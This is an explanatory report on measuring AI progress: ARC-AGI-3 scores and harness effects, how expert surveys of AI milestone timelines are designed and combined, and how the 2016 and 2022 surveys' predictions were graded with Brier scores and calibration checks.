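The baseline was even stricter at launch in March 2026, when it was set by the second-best of the ten people, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation had relaxed it by April. Every leading model scored below 1% under both versions, so none passed because of the change.

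The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. By September, whether a model had matched people depended on the software around it.

### How much the surrounding software adds

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and sends the model's moves back to it. It may also store notes, run code or suggest an approach. In the foundation's early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Researchers had designed the harnesses in this experiment around three of the public games, and the benefits did not reliably carry over to other games.

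Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The 99% score covers the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. They also used a second model to rerun games that had scored below 80%, and kept the better result. The best verified score on the hidden games at the time was 7.8%.

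OpenAI objected to the official harness because it discarded the model's reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two general settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, accepted such settings if they were available to all customers and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

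The foundation now tests models both with its standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
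|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra matched the human baseline in September 2026 and used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

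The 99.9% run cost more per game than the human testers did. It cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game. The testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to around $20 a game.

Practice on similar puzzles may also explain part of the gains. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. These results concern only Opus 5 and do not show that later models would also struggle.

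The foundation's 2026 competition was stricter, requiring entrants to make their programs public and run them without internet access. OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) counts 4,923 teams in the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and no one won the $700,000 grand prize. Open programs that anyone could run had not matched people on these games, although leading commercial models had.

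### A checklist for claims that an AI "beats humans" at a game

1. Who was the human, and how long had that person practised? "Human level" can mean a beginner, a paid tester, the median of those who finished or a world champion.
2. How does the claim combine several games? Look for the median, the number of games won and the worst result as well as the mean.
3. Did both sides get the same information? A list of every unit's position is easier to use than a picture of the screen.
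4. How fast and how accurately could the program act? Check its busiest few seconds, since an average over the whole game can hide superhuman bursts.
5. Which maps, characters and items did the rules exclude? If experts rely on the missing parts, the claim covers only the restricted game.
6. Were the levels new, and could the program have trained on similar ones? Hidden games made by somebody else are the best test of learning.
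7. What did the harness add? General memory is reasonable help, but a strategy that people wrote for the game is partly their achievement.
8. How many games did they play? If two teams are equally good, each has a one-in-four chance of winning 2–0. A longer series also gives people time to find a weakness.
9. Who ran the test, and did they report every attempt? Keeping the better of two runs raises the score even if the program has not improved.
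10. What did the program use that the score leaves out? Training time, thinking time and money may matter more than the number of moves to someone who wants to use the program.

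## How to collect expert predictions of milestones

The best-known predictions about Go, like most older predictions about AI, survive because somebody happened to write them down. A survey avoids this selection effect by asking many people the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Its designers still have to choose the experts, word the questions, pick a question format and combine the replies, and some of these choices shift the predicted dates by decades.

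### The record of older predictions

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read several histories of the field, traced famous predictions to their sources, and found only one clear period of over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. Many people believe instead that AI experts have been over-optimistic repeatedly, and that we should therefore discount what they predict now.

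Other notorious predictions are weaker evidence than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

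The excitement about AI in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. Few researchers then expected human-level AI soon.

The predictions in the earliest known survey, from 1972, were also less rash than the famous quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level computers within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022.

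Muehlhauser also examined a collection of 65 published forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to publish a date. One period of real over-optimism and a lopsided collection of forecasts are a poor basis for discounting every later prediction. This is Muehlhauser's own impression of the histories, though, and he wondered whether other readers would share it.

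### Choosing the experts

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 21% replied. Selecting experts by where they have published keeps organisers from picking people for their opinions, and others can use the same rule in later years. The invitation did not mention the topic, because people with strong views about the future of AI might have been especially keen to answer.

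Respondents had less experience and fewer citations than a sample of those who did not reply, averaging 2,741 citations against 4,528. This probably did little harm, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Where people had taken their first degree mattered much more. Those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. People from Asian universities made up 31% of respondents and 34% of non-respondents, so the sample roughly matched the field on the trait that mattered most. This comparison can't rule out differences that nobody measured.

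A conference list also leaves out experts in neighbouring fields. The omission seems harmless here, because Walsh asked a nearly identical question in a 2017 survey and got similar answers. The median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning authors.

### Wording the items

Grace and colleagues developed their questions in interviews with researchers and settled on 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They asked when each task would be feasible for one of the best-resourced labs, whether or not the lab chose to try. To keep the survey to about 12 minutes, they asked each person about four tasks chosen at random. The average task therefore received only 38 answers, and the StarCraft task received 24.

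The definition of HLMI was stricter than in an earlier survey, which asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Earlier surveys had produced median dates between 2035 and 2050. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) suggests that the stricter definition may partly explain the later date of 2057.

Asking some respondents when machines could do all occupations, instead of all tasks, had a much larger effect. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2061 and all occupations by 2138. When respondents gave a probability for 20 years ahead, the median was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations. But jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should also be able to do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

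The cause is uncertain. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found the same gap seven years later and suggested several possible reasons. Respondents reached the occupations question after answering questions about four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and one about a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through these hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

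Whatever the reason, two nearly equivalent questions produced dates 77 years apart, so neither date is a precise measure of what researchers believe, and it is better to quote both than only one.

### Choosing the form of the question

A fixed-probability question asks in how many years an event will reach a given probability. A fixed-year question asks how probable the event is within a given number of years. Grace and colleagues gave each form to half the respondents, using probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% for the first and periods of 10, 20 and 50 years for the second. Both forms ask for points on the same probability curve, so the answers should agree. If they did, every figure in the last column of this table would be 50%.

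| Milestone | Median years to a 50% chance | Median chance given for that many years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 40 | 30% |
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% |
| Reading text aloud like a voice actor | 10 | 50% |
| A song that passes for a particular artist's | 10 | 60% |

AI Impacts concluded that people consistently give later forecasts in the fixed-year form. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked ten tasks and disagreed with "consistently". Levermore counted five tasks with later fixed-year answers, three with the same answers and two with earlier ones. But for transcribing speech, one of the five counted as later, the published medians show an earlier forecast in the fixed-year form, with a 65% chance within ten years compared with 50% in the other form.

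But the ten tasks were not typical, because in nine of them the median fixed-probability answer for a 50% chance was exactly ten years. Across all 32 tasks, the fixed-year answers were later for 23, the same for 6 and earlier for 3. They were later for 16 of the 17 tasks where the fixed-probability median was not ten years. Many people probably wrote "10 years" or "50%" because these are round numbers, which would make the two forms appear to agree more often than they should. The overall pattern is clear, although the comparison for any single task is noisy, with about 19 people per form.

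The effect also appeared in later surveys. In 2023, answers to the fixed-probability form put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while answers to the fixed-year form put it 34 years away.

Misreading may explain a little of the gap between the two forms of the question. Some people seem to treat a fixed-year question as a request to divide 100% among the three dates. If they write 20%, 30% and 50%, they appear to give the event only a 50% chance of happening within 50 years. In 2023 the researchers removed answers in which the probability fell over time, along with some that added up to 100%, and the gap remained. Since nobody knows which form is more accurate, they give both equal weight.

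### Combining the answers

Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance by year 15, 50% by year 40 and 90% by year 100. Grace and colleagues turned these into a single forecast in three steps:

1. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's points. It gives the probability that the event has happened by year t as F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx ÷ (Γ(k) θᵏ). Here k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probability approach 100%. The fit uses the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared distances from the three points.
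2. For every future year, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves.
3. They read off the year in which this average reached 50%.

Suppose three people give an event a 50% chance of happening within 10, 40 and 200 years, respectively. In the simplest gamma curve, with k = 1, the probability by year t is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years in which the person gives the event a 50% chance. At year 36, the three probabilities are 92%, 46% and 12%, which average 50%.

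| Chance | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 years | 6 years | 30 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 40 years | 200 years | 36 years |
| 90% | 33 years | 133 years | 664 years | 350 years |

The average curve reaches 50% close to person B's date, but it is much more spread out than B's own forecast because A's forecast makes it start early and C's makes it finish late. The real survey's combined curve was spread out in the same way. It gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, but the median answer was 15 years when respondents were asked when HLMI would have a 10% chance (fixed-probability), and 1% when they were asked how likely it was within ten years (fixed-year). A minority who expected HLMI very soon pulled up the early part of the curve, so the 10% date does not represent the view of a typical researcher.

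In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) took the median k and the median θ across respondents and drew one curve from them. In the example, this would reproduce B's curve. They argue that the method is less sensitive to extreme answers and cite evidence that it is more accurate. Applied to the 2016 answers, it moved the HLMI date only from 2061 to 2058. The date for writing a bestseller was 2049 in the original paper but 2059 in theirs, presumably also because of the change in method.

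Neither method works well for people who think an event may never happen, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. In 2023 the researchers entered "never" as 100 million years.

### Repeating the survey

Researchers have repeated the survey four times. The dates are for a 50% chance.

| Survey | Conferences and journals | Replies | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
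| 2019 | 2 | 524 (20%) | 2060, with an easier definition | – |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues changed the most. They asked new respondents when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should be easier than doing every task, yet the predicted date hardly differed from the 2016 survey's. Of the 524 people who replied, only 296 gave usable forecasts.

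The team also asked the 2016 respondents the original question again to see whether individuals had changed their minds. In the 49 cases they could match, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for this shift to be statistically significant.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) returned to the 2016 wording for almost every question. The organisers even kept a mistake in the fixed-year question about HLMI, which had used 40 years instead of the intended 50, because correcting it would have made the answers harder to compare. The survey's forecast for HLMI was originally 2059 and became 2060 after small corrections to the analysis.

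In 2023, Grace and colleagues kept all 32 tasks, including any that AI might already have achieved, and added seven, such as building a payment website and replicating a machine-learning paper. They invited authors from four more conferences and journals, and paid respondents $50 after a pilot showed that this raised the response rate. Each task now received around 250 answers.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wider pool of experts does not explain this, because respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample. The form of the question does not explain it either, because even the fixed-year answers in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022. Biased wording affects the forecast date itself more than the change between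 two surveys that use the same wording. However, the dates for the 32 narrow tasks moved by only one year on average, so respondents had revised their view of general ability far more than that of particular skills.

The latest survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis used 1,580 of the 2,052 replies, after the researchers removed those from people they had invited by mistake. The researchers chose experts by the same rule as before, but they think the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences on the list.

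### Designing a survey for later grading

After grading the 2016 forecasts, Levermore pointed out that predictions about events are easier to grade than predictions about feasibility. A survey can include both. It can ask when a song composed by a program will enter the US Top 40, which gives graders a date to check, and when a program could write a song that good, which shows what researchers think labs could do.

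Some items should fall due within a year or two. In *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), 421 people predicted results for the end of 2025, many of them scores on named benchmarks, and the organisers promised in advance to resolve every forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how accurate the predictions were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so the organisers could also compare answers given before and after the announcement.

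Asking experts for several dates or probabilities helps with near misses. Suppose an expert gives an event a high probability of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July. A grader who looks only at the deadline must count this as a bad miss. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a full curve gives a probability for every date, so the grader can see how close the forecast was.

The published result also has to match the question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what percentage of them would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%, and the institute reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that the share of experts who choose "rapid" is different from the chance of rapid progress. If everyone is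 sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" is zero. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Organisers should publish their plan for combining the answers before they see them, as the 2019 and 2023 teams did. Zhang and colleagues later changed their method but also reported results from the planned one, so readers could see how much the change mattered. Organisers should also keep each person's anonymised answers, not only the medians, so that graders can try other ways of combining them and check whether some groups of experts predicted more accurately than others.

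## How to grade predictions: the 2016 and 2022 surveys

By early 2023, enough of the dates predicted in the 2016 survey had passed to start grading them. Two graders went through all 32 tasks that year and concluded that the experts had predicted well. But the 2022 repeat of the survey had produced much worse answers about the same tasks, some of which AI had already done. That makes it harder to say how much of the earlier success was due to skill.

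### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)².

Here n is the number of predictions, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. The four predictions in the table are invented.

| Prediction | Probability | Outcome | (p − o)² |
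|---|---|---|---|
| A program passes a bar exam | 90% | Happened | 0.01 |
| A robot loads a dishwasher | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| A program writes a hit song | 30% | Did not happen | 0.09 |
| A robot wins a foot race | 80% | Did not happen | 0.64 |

The squared errors add up to 0.90, so the score is 0.225. The foot race accounts for 71% of the total because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight. If the forecaster had said 60% for the race instead of 80%, the score would have been 0.155.

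Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural mark to beat, but it is too easy when most of the events don't happen. If 3 events in 10 happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without knowing anything about which ones will.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, a grader groups predictions with the same probability. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gave a 70% chance should happen. Good calibration does not make a forecaster useful, since someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated if 30% of the events happen.

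The check is weak when there are few predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of seven independent events a 50% chance. There is a 7 in 8 chance that between two and five of them will happen, which is 29% to 71%. With 700 events, the range with the same probability would be about 47% to 53%.

### How Levermore graded the 2016 survey

Levermore published a grading of the survey on 1 March 2023. It had five steps:

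1. He took the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance from the fixed-probability question. The fixed-year answers started at ten years, so they would not fall due until 2026.
2. He counted six and a half years from the survey to February 2023. He then allowed labs a year to carry out a feasible task, as the survey's definition did, and graded the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.
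3. He turned each task's three dates into one probability by rounding down. The dates for writing a good history essay were 2, 7 and 15 years, so at five and a half years he took the probability to be 10%. If even the 10% date was still to come, he rounded up to 10%.
4. He judged whether anyone had publicly done each task. He counted 10 as met and 22 as not met, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number met.
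5. He calculated the Brier score, which was 0.19.

To compare the number of tasks met with the number expected, he estimated finer probabilities by eye and added them up:

4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35.

The experts had therefore expected about nine milestones, and he found ten.

Levermore then tested whether other forecasts would have scored better. In one test he moved every date later or earlier by the same factor, and in another he shuffled the dates among the tasks. On 3 March he changed two verdicts after readers questioned them. He changed StarCraft from met to not met because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players, and explaining a game's moves from not met to met because ChatGPT turned out to do this well. The table gives the scores before and after these changes, from his revised version.

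| Forecasts | First score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times as far away | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Every date nearer by a factor of 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Every date nearer by a factor of 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate about the overall pace of progress and which areas would move fastest. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. He thought sceptics should move slightly towards the experts' dates as a result, but he found no evidence on whether people who predict well over five years also predict well over longer periods.

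### What the score of 0.21 is made of

The revised score is easy to rebuild from the published medians.

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Met | Share met | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |

The squared errors total 6.80, and dividing by the 32 tasks gives a score of 0.2125. Six tasks that were met despite a 10% forecast account for 71% of the total. One of these is explaining a game's moves. Changing it from not met to met increased its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81, which alone raised the score by 0.025. The change to StarCraft had no effect, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way.

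Levermore thought his rounding rule treated the experts unfairly, and it does look harsh for some tasks. The medians for phone banking were 3, 6 and 10 years. Linear interpolation between the first two gives a probability of 43% at five and a half years, but the rule rounds it down to 10%. Over all 32 tasks, rounding cuts the expected number of milestones from about 9.2 to 6.8.

However, using straight lines instead of rounding makes the experts' score only slightly worse, at 0.216. The higher probabilities improve the score on tasks that AI had done but worsen it on tasks it had not. In the worst case, Angry Birds, the probability rises from 50% to 80% and the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64.

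The tests with altered dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Applying the rounding rule to the published medians gives smaller penalties than Levermore reported. With every date 1.5 times as far away, the probability falls to 10% for nine of the ten tasks that AI had done and to 50% for poker, so the score is (9 × 0.81 + 0.25 + 22 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.24. With every date nearer by the same factor, the score is 0.25. The experts' own dates still score best, but by only 0.03 or 0.04. The shuffled score of 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27.

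The experts expected about 9.35 of the 32 tasks to be achieved, or 29%. A forecaster who knew only that figure and gave every task a 29% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. The experts' total was very accurate, but their separate dates for the 32 tasks barely improved their score. The shuffles show that they ordered the tasks better than chance, but they lost that advantage by giving 10% to many tasks that were more likely than that. Rounding accounts for part of this error.

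The score also has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way because it covers only 32 tasks, and that figure assumes the tasks are independent. Several were not, since a single advance in language models was enough for answering questions, writing essays and explaining moves.

### Alexander's grading of the 2016 survey

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander, a writer and psychiatrist, compared the year AI first did each task with the year by which the median expert had given it a 50% chance. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median and six that came later. He found the accuracy "mind-boggling" and was especially struck by the history essay, which the experts had predicted for 2023.

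The table in his article is a little less favourable than the count. It lists six milestones as early, two as on time and nine as late. AI reached three of the nine between half a year and a year late, and the other six were due by 2023 but had not happened.

Counting early and late milestones in 2023 is also biased toward early ones, because a task with a median date of 2026 could already be early but could not yet be late. A fairer test uses only the 11 tasks with median dates up to 2023, about half of which should have happened by their dates. Only two did, poker and the history essay. Of the 21 tasks with later dates, 6 had already happened. The experts were too optimistic about the tasks they thought were close and too pessimistic about several they thought were ten years away, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

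Alexander also looked at the range between each task's 10% date and its 90% date. Only one outcome had fallen outside its range. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI would have won at Angry Birds by the time he checked, and it had not. But the ranges were wide, often from 5 to 15 or 20 years, and most had not ended yet. About one in five outcomes should fall outside a 10% to 90% range, so a well-calibrated group would eventually miss about six of the 32 tasks.

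Whether a prediction was on time depends on how the grader combines the answers. The median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2019, the year the program Pluribus beat top professionals. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the 2016 answers and got a date of mid-2021, so by that method the prediction was two years too late.

### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts ran the repeat survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022 and still included tasks that AI had already done. By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the tasks by June 2023, and the 2022 respondents had predicted that all nine would happen later than they did.

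| Task | AI did it | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026.5 |
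| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no task could have been late by June 2023. The lack of late results therefore means little. The problem is that respondents had given eight of the nine successes less than a 10% chance of happening so early. If all 32 tasks had a 10% chance, a calibrated group would expect about three successes.

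The respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do a task and whether it had done so. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, and the 2016 respondents had put it among the first, but no program had yet beaten the best players.

### Did questions about finished tasks confuse people?

A respondent might reasonably assume that a survey about the future would not ask about something AI had done three years earlier. Someone who saw the poker question could have concluded that the organisers meant something harder, and given a date for that instead. Respondents could answer "zero years", and a few did.

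Alexander tested this explanation with tasks that nobody had publicly done when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out less than four months later, and the three judges Alexander relied on ruled that it met five of the milestones. Respondents had put those five between four and ten years away, and the three tasks finished by 2021 between three and five years away. They were therefore at least as wrong about tasks that had not already been done, so confusion cannot be the main reason for their errors.

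In a similar case, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers in autumn 2019 when a program would beat professional testers at all the Atari games. The researchers' combined answer was 2024, but DeepMind's Agent57 reached that milestone in March 2020.

### Did people just give a reasonable-sounding number?

Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, holds that forecasts put human-level AI about 30 years away no matter when they are made. Alexander suggests that something similar happens with smaller milestones, because people with no real idea pick a time frame that sounds sensible for a fairly hard problem.

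One survey could look much more accurate than the next even if neither group of respondents knew anything about when AI would do a task. If people always put a moderately hard task six years away, they will say 2022 in the 2016 survey and 2028 in the 2022 survey. If AI does the task in 2023, the 2016 answer is off by one year and the 2022 answer by five.

Every predicted date would have moved six years later between the surveys if respondents always placed milestones the same number of years away, and none would have moved if they had fixed dates in mind. The median task's date moved three years later, and Alexander places the experts about halfway between these two patterns. The mean shift was about one year later, because the dates for three hard tasks moved much earlier. The expected date for proving publishable theorems, for example, came forward by 29 years.

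The halfway figure doesn't show what happened to individual tasks. Only 5 of the 32 stayed exactly the same number of years away. Another 8 went from ten years away to five, which moved their predicted dates by just one year. In 2016 the median was exactly ten years for 15 tasks, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16. Respondents seem to have chosen a round number both times, but a smaller one in 2022 because they had noticed progress and roughly allowed for it.

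Other surveys also provide evidence against a constant distance between the survey and the forecast date. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022, so the distance shrank by eight years. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 milestones, even though they were asked when a result would be achieved and made public, a stricter condition than when it would be feasible. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, about a year after the 2022 one, 21 of the 32 dates had moved earlier and 11 later. With a constant distance, nearly all would have moved about a year later.

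The best test would ask the same people the same questions again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed a small group from 2016, who gave somewhat longer timelines for milestones than before when they answered in the fixed-probability form (p = 0.041). This result fits Platt's law better than the others do, but the change in wording from "feasible" to "achieved and made public" could also explain it. The evidence supports a weak version of the law, in which people rely on round numbers and revise them too slowly.

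### Did progress speed up?

The arrival of ChatGPT after the 2022 survey can't explain the respondents' answers about poker, grouping images or writing Python, because AI had done all three by 2021. It also does little to explain their answers about the five milestones that ChatGPT met. The survey asked about feasibility, and ChatGPT was only four months away, so a well-informed person in summer 2022 should have answered "now".

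Language models improved faster than the 2016 respondents had expected, while robots still could not fold laundry as well as shop staff. Even someone who knew the field well would have predicted dates that were too late for the language tasks if they had extrapolated from AI's average pace.

The 2022 respondents' main error was that many apparently did not know what AI could already do or was about to do. The random assignment of tasks made this likely, since a computer vision specialist might have to estimate when AI would reach a poker milestone. AI Impacts asked respondents for their "current best guesses" and told them to expect to spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire, which left little time to look anything up. Comparing specialists' answers with everyone else's would test this explanation directly.

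If this is right, the 2016 group probably knew no more about the individual tasks, and its guesses of five to ten years happened to fit a period that ended with a burst of success in language. The 2016 survey still deserves credit for its total, since a forecast of 2 or 25 of the 32 tasks by 2023 would have been badly wrong. But it is poor evidence that researchers can predict which task will come next.

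### Where the graders disagreed

Zhang and colleagues had earlier counted how many of the 2016 milestones were met by 1 January 2022. They found two, poker and Atari, while the 2016 answers had implied about four (95% interval 1 to 7). Alexander dates four milestones to 2021 or earlier: poker, grouping images, building a 3D scene from a video and writing Python. Only poker appears on both lists.

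| Task | Zhang and colleagues, to January 2022 | Levermore, to February 2023 | Alexander, to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Met in 2020 | Not met | Not met |
| Python | Not counted | Met | Met in 2021 |
| History essay | Not counted | Not met | Met in 2023 |
| Transcribing speech | Not counted | Met | Met in 2022 in one table, not met in another |
| StarCraft | Not met | Met, then not met | Not met |

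Some of these differences come from paraphrase. The AI Impacts wording for Atari required a program to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games". Alexander's table paraphrases this as beating the best human players, which is a far higher standard. By the original wording, Agent57 met the milestone in 2020, unless "all" includes games outside the usual benchmark. For speech, the survey's standard was "a typical human", and a grader who uses professional transcribers as the standard will reach a different verdict.

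The Python task was ambiguous even in its full wording, which supposed that the system was given "only" a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models have usually trained on published code that includes sorting programs, so they fail the task if "given" covers training. Levermore applied the limit only to what the model receives when someone sets it the task.

Graders also required different kinds of evidence. Zhang and colleagues thought that several language tasks might already be feasible, but knew of nobody who had tested recent models on them. Levermore looked for but did not find a public example of a ChatGPT essay with a high mark. A reader then had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay, which got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, just after Levermore's cut-off. He thought it would meet the criterion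 and had probably been fully developed by February, which should be enough for a question about feasibility.

These verdicts can change the conclusion. If Levermore had counted both Atari and the essay as met, each would have added 0.025 to the experts' score, bringing it to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything.

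## The 2016 predictions after ten years

The 2016 survey's ten-year predictions, which Levermore had to leave out in 2023, came due in May and June 2026. Nobody appears to have published grades for them. The grades below cover 13 of the 32 tasks and are this report's own judgement.

### Rules for the verdicts

The predictions are the median ten-year probabilities that AI Impacts published. The survey allowed a lab up to a year to carry out a feasible task, so a task that was feasible in June 2026 might not have a public result until June 2027. Results from late 2026 therefore count, and a task marked "not met" could still pass by mid-2027.

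"Met" means a program or robot has publicly reached the level the task describes, or has passed a clearly harder test. "Disputed" means a careful reader of the task's wording could defend either verdict. Disputed tasks still get a provisional verdict so that they can be counted in the score.

### Mathematics

The Putnam is an annual contest for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems worth ten points each. Survey respondents estimated when a program would perform "as well as the best human entrants". Their median date was 2051, and their median chance of success within ten years was 5%.

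In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model might have trained on solutions. The problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026 were new, so AI systems couldn't have trained on their solutions. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that several systems got perfect scores. The Olympiad is for school pupils, but its hardest problems are about as difficult as the Putnam's. The milestone has been met about 25 years before the median predicted date.

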